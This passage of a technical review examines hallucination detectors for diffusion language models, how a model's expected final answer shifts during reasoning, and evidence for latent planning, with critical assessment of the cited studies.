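| TRE | entropy when each token is filled in | no | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| TDGNet | attention and hidden states | yes | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

A detector may do worse on questions unlike those it was trained on. Qian and colleagues trained detectors on one of the three datasets and tested them on another. Across the six possible training and test pairs, DynHD's average AUROC was 0.73 and TraceDet's was 0.66. DynHD transferred well from TriviaQA to HotpotQA (0.85) but poorly from HotpotQA to CommonsenseQA (0.65).

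TRE needs no training, so it avoids this problem and is more attractive for new data. But its designers chose the formula after examining entropy curves from the same models and datasets, so these scores are not a completely fresh test. Zhang and colleagues report that DeMTS transfers between tasks, and Hemmat and colleagues cite tests across models in support of TDGNet.

### Why entropy over time is not consistency

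TraceDet, DynHD and TRE use only entropy, which measures how spread out a prediction is, not which token it favours. Suppose the correct answer is "Galway", and one draft gives "Galway" a probability of 0.90, "Mayo" 0.08 and everything else 0.02. If the next draft swaps the first two probabilities, the entropy is still 0.38 nats, so these detectors would register no change even though the answer has gone from right to wrong. The KL divergence between the two drafts is 1.98 nats.

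On three of the four maths benchmarks in *Time Is a Feature*, the final entropy was similar for wrong answers whether or not the model had given the right answer in an earlier draft. Entropy can therefore help identify a wrong answer without showing whether the model had a better one earlier.

TDGNet and DeMTS are harder to classify. Hidden states and internal representations will often change when the predicted token changes, so both detectors may detect the change indirectly, but neither directly measures whether two drafts give the same answer. Of the methods described so far, only temporal semantic entropy does, and the evidence for it comes from maths problems and two closely related models. The high AUROC values on factual questions are evidence that uncertainty during revision helps to detect hallucination, but they don't show whether inconsistency between drafts does.

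That test would be easy to add, because the detectors already save the distributions they use to calculate entropy. A researcher could extract the answer from each draft on TriviaQA, calculate temporal semantic entropy, and check whether it improves on TRE's score.

### How far the scores can be trusted

The detectors are harder to rank than the table of results suggests. DynHD's figures for TraceDet and the seven older baselines are identical to those Chang and colleagues published, and the same baseline figures appear in *TRE*. The later papers almost certainly copied them instead of running the methods again. But Chang and colleagues tested on 200 questions per dataset and had Qwen3-8B judge the open-ended answers, while Qian and colleagues tested on 300 and used GPT-4o-mini. Part of the difference between detectors could therefore come from the test questions or the judge.

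That part may be large. Semantic entropy, which measures how much several answers differ in meaning, has an AUROC of 0.44 for LLaDA-8B on CommonsenseQA in the figures from Chang and colleagues, and 0.64 in those from Hemmat and colleagues. This difference of 0.20, for the same method, model and dataset, is larger than DynHD's average lead over TraceDet.

The tests are also small. With 200 questions, half of them answered incorrectly, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.75 is about 0.03. The judges also make mistakes. Qwen3-8B agreed with people on 90% of TriviaQA answers and 84% of HotpotQA answers, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with them 94% of the time.

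The five detectors are also not independent. TraceDet and TDGNet share three authors, and DynHD, TRE and DeMTS share three others. All five papers tested LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, partly because few other open diffusion models supply the necessary data at each step. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that results could differ for long summaries, conversations and code.

### Comparing parallel runs

OSCAR compares separate runs instead of successive drafts. It starts eight runs on the same question and has each one fill the positions in a different random order. It calculates the entropy of the eight final tokens at every position. If five runs put "Galway" at a position and three put "Mayo", the entropy is 0.66 nats, whatever probability each run gave its token. The idea is that an early mistake makes the rest of the answer more likely to agree with it, so an answer that depends on the order of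 filling is probably not well supported by what the model learned in training.

This score needs no labels and measures disagreement between actual tokens. But it is closer to self-consistency than to a comparison of Q and P, because it uses only the final draft of each run. The answer could change several times during a run without affecting the score, as long as all eight runs end with the same answer.

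Shah and colleagues add a correction stage that masks the uncertain stretches again and refills them, with a retrieved Wikipedia passage as extra context. They report an average AUROC of 0.87 for LLaDA-8B when GPT-4o judges the answers, and 0.76 when an answer must match the reference exactly. They report 0.83 for the disagreement score without correction, about the same as TRE.

The average score of 0.87 is hard to explain by disagreement between runs alone. It includes CommonsenseQA, where the answers are single tokens and the runs nearly always agree. If the CommonsenseQA score were no better than chance, the average could not exceed 0.83, even with perfect scores on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Either the few disagreements on CommonsenseQA are unusually informative, or the correction stage contributes to what the paper presents as detection.

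## Following the expected final answer through a chain of reasoning

When a left-to-right model reasons before it answers, its answer has no fixed position. In the word problem about eggs, "18" might be the 60th token of one solution and the 200th of another, so comparing two predictions for t+k would mostly compare unrelated parts of sentences. Researchers therefore make the final answer the target, wherever it appears. Q is the distribution over possible answers partway through the reasoning, and P is the distribution over the same answers later.

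### Three ways to get an answer distribution

Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, define the distribution after t tokens of reasoning as

$$p_t(a) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid \text{question}, x_1, \ldots, x_t) \; P(a \mid \text{question}, x_1, \ldots, x_t, c)$$

where a is an answer and c is one possible way to finish the reasoning. This is the rollout marginal with answers in place of tokens. Counting answers also avoids most of the trouble with equivalent wordings, since "18", "18 dollars" and "eighteen" can all count as the same answer.

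A researcher can estimate this distribution by resampling the rest of the reasoning through to the final answer. Two other methods take less compute and give related distributions. One cuts the reasoning off and forces the model to answer immediately, and the other trains a probe to predict the answer from the hidden states.

| Method | What the distribution describes | Cost at each point |
|---|---|---|
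| Resampling | where the model's reasoning would end up | many full continuations |
| Forced answer | what the model would answer if it had to stop now | a few tokens |
| Probe | what a trained classifier can extract from the hidden states | almost nothing after training |

Resampling, forced answers and probes can give different results without any of them being faulty. Suppose a model has to say whether a long string of digits contains an odd or an even number of sevens. It checks the digits one at a time without making mistakes, and is halfway through. Every resampled continuation ends with the right answer, so resampling gives that answer a probability of 1. If the model can't count the remaining sevens without writing out its steps, forcing it to answer now gives the right answer a probability of about 0.5, and a probe probably does no better. The results differ because resampling lets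 the model finish counting, while the other two methods don't.

Only resampling measures p_t directly, but it is noisy with few samples. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues used 16 continuations at each point, which gives a standard error of 0.125 for an answer with a probability of 0.5. The meaning of a probe's prediction depends on its training labels, which can be the answer the model went on to give, the correct answer, or the resampled distribution.

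### Tokens that redirect the answer

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, used resampling to look for "forking tokens", single tokens that lead a response towards a different outcome. GPT-3.5 first wrote one response to each question. At every token position in that response, the researchers listed up to ten candidate tokens with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answers. The researchers weighted these answers by the candidates' probabilities to get an answer distribution at every position.

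In one example, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. At first, the leading answer was Robin Tunney, which is correct. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", the start of "Mia Sara", and the probability abruptly concentrated on that wrong answer. Confidence in the final answer rose from about 40% at the first token to nearly 100% at the last. Replacing "Mia" with "Robin" at token 34 led to completely different answers.

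To find such jumps automatically, Bigelow and colleagues measured how far each answer distribution was from the one at the start. They then used Bayesian change-point detection, a statistical method, to fit straight-line segments to this distance and estimate where, if anywhere, the line broke. They also calculated the probability that ordinary sampling would finish a response without choosing a token that leads to a very different answer distribution. The threshold for "very different" was a distance of 0.6, which with two possible answers is equivalent to one answer's probability rising from 50% to about 92%.

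| Task | Responses with a change point (%) | Chance of avoiding a major fork (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip (tracking a coin through several flips) | 0 | 20 |
| LastLetter (joining the last letters of four names) | 63 | 30 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice maths) | 30 | 33 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 27 | 18 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 43 | 13 |
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 32 | 26 |
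| StoryCloze (writing a story with one of two endings) | 7 | 27 |

CoinFlip has no change points but only a 20% chance of avoiding a fork, because small risks at many tokens add up. Some forks were in surprising places. In one GSM8K problem, the likely answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket or wrote "by".

I would treat these percentages as rough because most tasks had 30 questions, so the standard error of a change-point figure can reach 9 points. The formula for the answer distribution also weights every continuation by its probability, although sampling already makes likely continuations more common. This may count probability twice and let a few continuations dominate. The change-point method would also miss a complete reversal between two answers, from 90/10 to 10/90, if the response started at 50/50, because both are equally far from the start.

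Bigelow and colleagues suggest that models may decide on the outcome as they write, whereas people usually plan some of what they will say. Forking tokens don't show whether this is true. The "Robin" and "Mia" continuations were both likely before token 34, and choosing one added new information. Because the distributions come from rollouts, a model that samples its text would pass a martingale test no matter how sharply its responses fork.

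### What hidden states contain about the other paths

Analysing one response took about a million tokens, which cost roughly $2 with GPT-3.5. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried to get the same information from hidden states. They resampled responses by Llama-3.2 3B Instruct to ten AQuA questions, then trained linear probes to predict the resampled distribution from the hidden state at a single token.

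The average KL divergence between the two was 0.11 at layer 8, compared with 0.85 for always putting all the probability on the most common answer. This divergence is the readout error, computed over answers instead of tokens. Much of the information is in the text itself. When Zur and colleagues gave the same text to a different model, Gemma-2 2B, and trained probes on that model's hidden states, the divergence was 0.19. Only the improvement from 0.19 to 0.11 suggests that Llama's states contain something about its future answers that another model can't get from reading the text.

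Even that comparison is weak evidence. The held-out tokens apparently came from the same responses as the training tokens, and neighbouring tokens usually have similar answer distributions, so both probes could do much worse on new questions. Gemma-2 2B is also the smaller model and may simply represent the text less well.

Zur and colleagues also tested whether the model is easier to steer while several answers are still possible. They took 500 responses that ended in a chosen answer and 500 that didn't, subtracted the average hidden state of one group from that of the other, and added the difference to the model's hidden states as it wrote. In one question, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the model has to calculate the profit or loss at 25.75. The correct answer is a 3% profit. At token 114 the model wrote "loss", and the answer distribution moved sharply to a 3% loss. Steering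 towards "3% profit" often worked before this token but almost never after it.

Across the tokens of this response, the correlation between steering success and the unsteered probability of "3% profit" was 0.57 on logarithmic scales. This supports the claim that a model is easier to steer towards an answer it might have given anyway, which is narrower than Zur and colleagues' conclusion that models are most steerable when they are least certain. They steered only four examples, chosen because the model was uncertain about them.

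### Answers that can be decoded before the text gives them

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared probes and forced answers with what a reader could tell from the text. It studied two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. The attention probe combines the hidden states of all the tokens so far, with more weight on the informative ones, and predicts which of four options the model will eventually choose. The reader was another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which saw the reasoning up to the same point and had to name the answer the reasoning model had settled on, or reply that it couldn't tell.

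On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU whose questions mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answer often matched the eventual answer from the start. The text monitor took much longer to match it as often. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when it continues without revealing an answer that the model already holds with confidence. They measure this by the difference in how the probe's and monitor's accuracy rise over a response. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model showed a considerable mismatch even on GPQA-Diamond's hard questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, their Goodfire summary, the researchers explain that they use "performative" to describe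 this mismatch, not to accuse the model of deception.

Some of the mismatch arises because the monitor's instructions allowed it to give no guess, while the probe always had to choose an option. Also, a correct forced answer at the start shows that the model can answer immediately, but the later reasoning may still have an influence.

Stopping the reasoning early is a better test of that. The researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's choice as the answer. On MMLU-Redux, this saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. (The paper's abstract gives a saving of up to 80%.) On GPQA-Diamond, Goodfire reports saving 33% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy. So once the probe was confident, further reasoning rarely improved the answer, even on hard questions.

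In smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the answer was harder to decode at the start of the reasoning. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the reasoning. A larger model can recall the answer to an exam question that a smaller one has to work out.

A different readout can give the opposite impression. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, an online post, describes linear probes on Gemma-3 27B that used the hidden state at one token to predict the correct answer to 500 two-option questions. Their accuracy stayed near chance until the last 40 tokens of responses that averaged 260 tokens. The post concludes that the model mostly works out its answer at the end. But Boppana and colleagues' single-token linear probes also failed, reaching at most 32% accuracy on four-option questions,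 where their best attention probe averaged 88% across all positions. The post's probes might therefore have missed an early answer, although its questions came from MMLU-Pro and were harder, so the model may really have reached its answers later.

### How far ahead the reasoning is visible

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* that models have a short planning horizon, which sounds incompatible with *Reasoning Theater*. Their readout, Tele-Lens, passes a hidden state through a small trained network and then the model's own unembedding matrix. Separate versions predict the next eight tokens, the length of the reasoning and the final answer. They tested Tele-Lens on twelve tasks with Qwen3-32B and with a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on those tasks.

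In the Parity task, which resembles the example with the sevens, the model must decide whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times. The table shows the probe's average probability for the final answer just after the model counted each of the last four digits.

| Model | Fourth-last digit | Third-last | Second-last | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the tasks | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
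| Qwen3-32B | not given | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

With one digit to go, the probe still did no better than chance, although the prompt had contained the whole string from the start. The probe could then detect the answer almost at once. On questions about common sense or general knowledge, its accuracy was well above chance within the first few tokens of reasoning.

This matches the pattern in *Reasoning Theater*, where answers appear early on easy questions and late on questions that require the model to calculate. Xu and colleagues interpret the early answers as a rough impression of the question, not the result of reasoning the model has already planned. In support of this, the early probe was less accurate on almost every task than the model was when it answered without reasoning.

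The results for the other targets also suggest short foresight. Using the model trained on the tasks, Tele-Lens had the right token among its top five more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy mostly declined for later ones. Tasks with repetitive reasoning, such as Parity, were an exception. The probe could predict the length of the reasoning for Parity, but it only needed the length of the input, because longer strings take longer to count. It predicted length poorly in a task about following a path through a network, where the length of the reasoning can't be inferred from the input.

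Xu and colleagues then estimated whether a response was right by averaging the entropy of the answer probe's distribution over the five tokens where it was lowest. For the model trained on the tasks, this gave an average AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for the best measure averaged over the whole response. The improvement was large on MMLU (0.73 against 0.53) and small on GPQA (0.56 against 0.51).

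The five tokens were usually near the end of the reasoning, so this mostly measures how confident the probe was once the model had finished, and doesn't compare early and later predictions. A version for ordinary next-token probabilities averages only the 100 most uncertain tokens. With Qwen3-32B, it raised the average AUROC of perplexity from 0.72 to 0.78. Applying the same selection to entropy helped on most tasks but lowered the AUROC on MATH from 0.92 to 0.70.

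### Whether an unsteady probe predicts maths errors

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) used changes in a probe's output over time as the signal. Their maths probe predicts whether the final answer will be wrong, not which answer it will be. They ran it at every token to get a curve, then gave a classifier features of that curve, including its average, its trend and how often it crosses its mean. They tested seven reasoning models from the Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma-4 families.

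The curve depends heavily on how the probe combines tokens. When the probe used only the latest token, its output moved by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, most likely because the readout was unstable and not because the model really changed. Keeping the strongest activation so far in each of the probe's internal dimensions made the curve much steadier.

The researchers trained the classifier on six of the seven subject areas in MATH and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every area and model. With the curve features, it beat a single reading of the probe in 38 of 49 cases and raised the AUROC by an average of 0.063. It relied most on measures of volatility, such as how often the curve crossed its mean, but for predicting harmful responses it relied mainly on where the curve ended.

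However, the classifier was almost as accurate with only the first 5% of the reasoning as with all of it. Chrabąszcz and colleagues take this to mean that instability appears immediately. It could also mean that the classifier is detecting hard questions, especially since its input includes the probe's curve over the prompt. Either way, a signal that early can't depend on the model abandoning a correct answer halfway through a solution.

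The method was also unreliable on a new dataset. When the researchers trained the classifier on GSM8K and tested it on MATH, or the reverse, it did no better than the single reading for the five Llama and Qwen models. For the two Gemma models, it gained 0.243 and 0.566 on GSM8K, where their single readings were weakest. Some single readings on GSM8K had an AUROC as low as 0.31, which is worse than guessing, and reversing such a score would raise the AUROC to 0.69. A large gain over such a poor baseline is therefore weak evidence that volatility predicts errors.

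### Corrections, slips and finished calculations

A measure of volatility doesn't show whether the model moved toward the correct answer or away from it. With only two possible answers, the KL divergence is the same whether the probability of the correct one rises from 0.1 to 0.9 or falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues distinguish such paths by when the correct answer has the highest probability.

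| Path | At the start | In between | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | another answer leads | varies | correct answer leads |
| Detour success | correct answer leads | loses the lead for a time | correct answer leads |
| Escape | correct answer leads | varies | another answer leads |
| Failed rescue | another answer leads | correct answer leads for a time | another answer leads |

One study resampled responses from sixteen open models every 16 tokens, using four sets of maths and science questions. Models with similar accuracy had quite different mixtures of paths that the expected final answer took through a response. Even when two models' responses to the same question had similar entropy throughout, their leading answers could differ.

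With 16 continuations at each point, some of the movement in the estimated probabilities is sampling noise. Even if two answers each stay at exactly 50%, their estimates will change by about 0.14 from one point to the next. The lead will often switch as a result, so close contests will seem to have a series of reversals even when the underlying probabilities are constant.

The combinations of model and task with the highest accuracy had fewer switches and settled earlier. Those with the shortest reasoning switched more and were right 18.6% of the time. These differences don't show that switching identifies a given model's wrong responses, because weaker models may both switch more and make more mistakes. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues leave error prediction as an open question.

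A researcher who has the correct answers can easily determine a shift's direction, but someone monitoring a model usually doesn't have them. Timing can help, because the text written just before a shift may explain it. In the Parity task, the shift follows the last digit and marks the end of a calculation. In a question about Python 3 from *Reasoning Theater*, DeepSeek-R1 first favoured an option that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in it reached 90%. At step 38, the model identified the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction moved to another option, a correction that a detector of large shifts would have flagged.

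On a physics question in *Forking Paths*, the model wrote out an equation whose result is 8.9, the correct answer, but then mistakenly gave the result as 9.8. At the first digit of that result, "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%. The answer distribution had been uncertain for most of the response, but at that token it became concentrated on the wrong option.

Words such as "wait" do not reliably show when the probe's prediction shifts. Boppana and colleagues counted the steps where DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realization on MMLU-Redux. These made up 4.5% of steps in ordinary responses and 2.0% in responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, so they are related to uncertainty in the response as a whole. But they did not consistently come just before or just after a shift. In DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations tended to follow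 shifts, while in GPT-OSS-120B such steps tended to come first. The pattern also changed with the number of steps the researchers allowed between the two.

A shift is probably more useful for finding a claim to check than for judging the answer. In the question about the actress, the largest shift came at the words "Mia Sara", just after the model had given her a birth date in 1972. She was born in 1967, so checking that date would have exposed the error.

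## Deciding whether a gap is a changed plan

A language model reads "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and has to write a rhyming second line. At the line break, a readout gives "rabbit" a high probability as the seventh word of the new line. When the model reaches that position, its own prediction gives "rabbit" a probability near zero. The model may have dropped a word it was preparing, but any of three more ordinary causes would produce the same gap.

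| Explanation | How it could happen here | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| New text settled an open question | The model wrote "His hunger was a powerful", which suits "habit" but not "rabbit" | Sample many second lines and count the endings |
| The readout was wrong | The readout had learned that carrots go with rabbits, but the model never favoured the word | Compare the readout with the samples |
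| The wording moved | The model wrote "little" before "rabbit", so the word came one position later | Look for the word anywhere in the line |
| The model dropped a plan | "Rabbit" was shaping the line, then lost its influence | Intervene on the hidden states |

Sampling can check the first three explanations, but not the last.

### What a plan has to do

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that being able to decode a future word from a model's hidden states is not enough to call it planned. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can predict its output far ahead, although the task needs no planning. They require the internal representation of a future word to do two things:

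- **Forward planning:** it causes the model to write that word, more than one token later.
- **Backward planning:** it also causes the model to write words that lead up to it.

After "The capital of Texas", for example, a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning. But the model would write "is" next with or without that representation, so there is no backward planning.

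Hanna and Ameisen found both in a simple task. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the open model Qwen-3 14B continues with "an", which is right only if the next word starts with a vowel, as "accountant" does. They used transcoders, auxiliary networks that represent part of each layer's activity as a large set of features, each ideally tied to one concept. They found that features for "accountant" were already active at "is".

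Switching off such features made "an" less likely where the model had correctly chosen it. Where the model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features did not help. The features hardly affected cases where "a" was correct, probably because "a" is the more common article and the model writes it by default.

One objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the model also chooses correctly between "is" and "are" in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where that explanation is much less plausible.

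Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turn the idea into a test for individual features. A feature counts as planning for a future token if it passes both parts:

- **Future-token encoding:** applying the model's unembedding matrix to the feature's direction puts the token among the top results.
- **Precursor influence:** the researchers subtract that direction from the hidden state at an early position and let the model continue. The next token must change, at least one token before the target must change, and the target must disappear from the output.

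They call it improvisation when a feature encodes the token but matters only immediately before the model writes it. They label a case "can't say" if the token was already in the prompt or the intervention produces nonsense.

The test requires the words before the target to change, but it doesn't require the original words to suit the target better than the new ones do. A large change to a hidden state can send the text in another direction, and the target may disappear for that reason alone. In one programming task, Gemma-2-2B wrote a formula containing a "2". Suppressing a feature for "2" made it write a different kind of solution, so the researchers classified the feature as planning. But this feature was in the first layer, at the word "find" in the task description, where the model had done hardly any computation, so the feature seems unlikely to have held a plan for the formula.

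A sorting task provides more convincing evidence. Suppressing a feature for "1" made the model close a bracket instead of writing a comma. The comma had to come before the instruction containing the "1", so the feature was helping the model prepare to write the "1".

In other ways, the test is stricter than Hanna and Ameisen's definition. It misses plans that affect only tokens after the next one. It can also miss a plan for a rhyme sound, because such a plan need not specify a particular word.

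### Evidence from rhyme

Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku is the best-known evidence of planning in a language model. Haiku completed the carrot couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". This also changed the words before the rhyme to suit the new ending, so the example shows both forward and backward planning.

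They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. Sometimes, though, little earlier in the line led up to that word. In a poem about a bot named Claude, injecting "green" produced "who tried to be helpful and green". The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

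Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on a closed model, so Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) developed a simpler method in *What's the Plan?* and applied it to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They collected first lines for ten groups of rhyming words, such as those ending in "-ing" or "-ight". To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they took the difference between the two groups' average hidden states, multiplied it by 1.5, and added the result at only one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, the steered rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering.

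To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in that word again. If the remaining words had been leading up to a rhyme, the model should often produce that rhyme again without the first line. All 23 models did this more often than chance, and lines steered toward a new rhyme led back to it about as often as ordinary lines led back to the original one.

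A successful change of rhyme is weak evidence of forward planning, although Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal. A model can attend to the last word of the first line when it produces the rhyme. Changing the hidden state at that word may then work much like changing the word in the prompt.

Ma and Rui looked for models that store the rhyme at the line break instead. In the largest model of each family they tested, a probe predicted the rhyming word clearly better from the hidden state at the line break than from the hidden state at the first word of the new line.

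They then copied hidden states between runs. For example, one prompt's first line ended in "fright", and another prompt had the same line ending in "fear". They put the hidden states from the "fear" run into the "fright" run at one position, across all layers, and counted how often the new line rhymed with "fear". The table gives the percentages over five such pairs, with 20 sampled lines each.

| Model | States copied at the last word | States copied at the line break |
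|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. Copying one layer at a time showed that the influence moved from the last word to the line break at around layer 30. Five attention heads carried most of this influence. Copying only the information that passed through them changed the rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for copying the whole state at the best single layer. Maar and colleagues similarly found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma3 27B and in Gemma2 9B, a model Ma and Rui did not test.

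In the other models, the probe detected information at the line break that had almost no influence on the rhyme. Ma and Rui counted rhymes but did not measure whether the preceding words changed to fit them, so even the Gemma-3-27B result is only about forward planning.

The studies disagree about backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen also steered Qwen-3 models towards new rhymes. The 14-billion-parameter model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while without steering it rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. In the larger models, steering changed the middle of the line more than random sampling did.

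The researchers then removed the last word from both the original and the steered lines and had the model finish them while steering it towards the new rhyme. The steered lines had different words, but the model produced the new rhyme about equally often after either line. A test for backward planning should therefore check whether the changed words make the new rhyme more likely, not just whether the words changed.

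The two methods could err in opposite directions. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while the model chose the last word, so the steering may have supplied the rhyme and hidden a modest contribution from the earlier words. Maar and colleagues' steering vector averages the states of words such as "light" and "night", so it may carry their imagery as well as their sound. A line about gold would then lead to "light" even if the model had not planned a rhyme. Running both tests on the same lines would help settle this. For now, backward planning of rhymes looks weak in open models, though stronger in the larger ones.

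Planning may also vary between models on the same poem. Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature passed both parts of their test. The features for "habit" mattered only at the final word, so the model seems to have improvised.

### Information that a model may not use

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, make a much broader claim. They trained small networks, called probes, to predict properties of a whole response from the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The six properties included the response's length, the number of reasoning steps, which animal would appear in a story, and whether the answer would be correct. The probes did better than guessing on all six, and mostly still did on a different dataset.

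Dong and colleagues call this planning, but the probes may only have detected something about the prompt, such as how hard a maths problem is. Similarly, in the Parity task, the length of the input was enough to predict the length of the reasoning. The researchers leave open whether these representations influence the response.

Hanna and Ameisen tested that with the animal stories. Given the first sentence of a story, the model had to add a sentence introducing an animal. In Llama-3-8B, they could predict the animal about as well as Dong and colleagues had. They then replaced all the hidden states at the prompt's last token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the story switched to the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time, and usually the original animal didn't change.

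This is good evidence that the state the probe read did not determine the animal. It doesn't rule out a plan stored elsewhere, because the model could draw on all the earlier words of the prompt. But the sentences give little sign of preparation. One introduced "a small, curious fox", and those adjectives would suit many other animals.

The same caution applies when a probe's prediction changes partway through a response. Dong and colleagues found that probe accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. They interpret this as an initial plan, then a focus on local wording, then a clearer plan. But they reused probes apparently trained on the end of the prompt, and hidden states in the middle of a sentence may store the same information differently, so the drop could come from readout error.

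The model may also have represented other candidates from the start, alongside the readout's top one. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) compressed hidden states into a small set of codes and measured how much information different codes shared. It found that models kept information about correct continuations they did not go on to write, and that how far ahead the states carried information depended on the task. The method gives only averages over many prompts, so it can't show which alternatives a model held in a given case. Still, Haiku represented both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. If a model like that ends on "habit", it may have chosen between two candidates without ever having settled on "rabbit".

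### Plans that shift as the model writes

Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, suggest why early predictions might be unreliable even in a model that plans well. They treat planning as Bayesian updating. If I is the text so far and s is a possible continuation, then

$$P(s \mid I) \propto P(I \mid s) \, P(s)$$

where P(s) is the model's general tendency to produce that continuation, and P(I | s) is how well it fits the text. A prompt written by a person differs somewhat from text the model would write, so many continuations seem to fit and the general tendency has a strong influence at first. As the model adds its own text, it becomes surer about what fits, and its plan shifts and then settles.

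In the first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B each wrote 69 lists of 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults. The researchers used regression to predict later guesses from the hidden states. The predictions were much less accurate for guesses further ahead. But at a fixed distance of eight tokens, or about three guesses, they became more accurate as the list grew. By the end of the list, the hidden states accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in Llama's guesses and almost all of it in Qwen's.

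This fits a plan that settles, but a list that becomes repetitive would give the same result. The models used greedy decoding, which can lead to repetition, and a repeated pattern is easy to predict without a plan. Each regression also had only 69 examples, with more than 3,500 numbers per hidden state, and Yan and colleagues apparently measured the fit on those same examples.

In the second experiment, the models read 64 numbers drawn from a known bell curve and continued the list. The first numbers they generated were often too low, and the later ones moved closer to the true average. To test whether the unfamiliar input caused the bias, the researchers then had each model continue a list of 64 numbers it had generated itself.

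| True average | Llama's first number, after real samples | Llama's first number, after its own samples |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43.7 | 49.2 |
| 30 | 29.4 | 33.7 |
| 10 | −1.9 | 9.4 |
| 0 | −9.6 | −2.7 |
| −10 | −14.5 | −14.3 |
| −30 | −31.8 | −34.3 |
| −50 | −47.7 | −49.8 |

Each figure is an average over 100 runs. The model's own text clearly reduced the bias for averages of 50, 10 and 0, but increased it for 30 and −30. Qwen showed no statistically significant difference for any of the seven averages. Support for the theory is therefore mixed.

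Even if the theory is right, a shift of this kind wouldn't by itself count as a changed plan. The model's own words cause it, as happens when new text settles an open question. Neither experiment intervened on the hidden states, so neither establishes that the early representation shaped the text before the shift.

### A protocol for attributing a changed plan

The following protocol combines the tests above with resampling. Most existing studies stop after its second step. They can show that a representation of a plan influences later words, but they don't follow the plan through an ordinary run until the model drops it.

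1. **Find the candidate.** Read the early prediction and choose a word or group of words to follow. Count it wherever it ends the line, so that one extra word doesn't look like a change of plan. Check the readout against sampled continuations, and note any rival candidates.

2. **Show that it acts.** Suppress the candidate's representation at every early position that carries it, then sample again. The candidate should appear less often at the end, and the words before it should suit it less. To check the words, remove the first line and the last word, as Maar and colleagues did, and have the unaltered model finish both the original and the new lines. A random change of the same size should not have these effects.

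3. **Resample the text in between.** Generate many continuations from the unaltered prefix. Just before the last word of each, measure how much the early candidate still matters. If y is the candidate and v is the text in between, then

$$\text{influence}(v) = P(y \mid \text{prefix}, v) - P(y \mid \text{prefix with } y \text{ suppressed}, v)$$

   The words v are the same in both terms, so the difference comes only from suppressing the candidate.

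4. **Compare like with like.** Set the run in question beside resampled lines whose words suit the candidate equally well. If its influence is far lower than in those lines, the model has changed its plan. If the words no longer suit the candidate, the text is enough to explain the gap.

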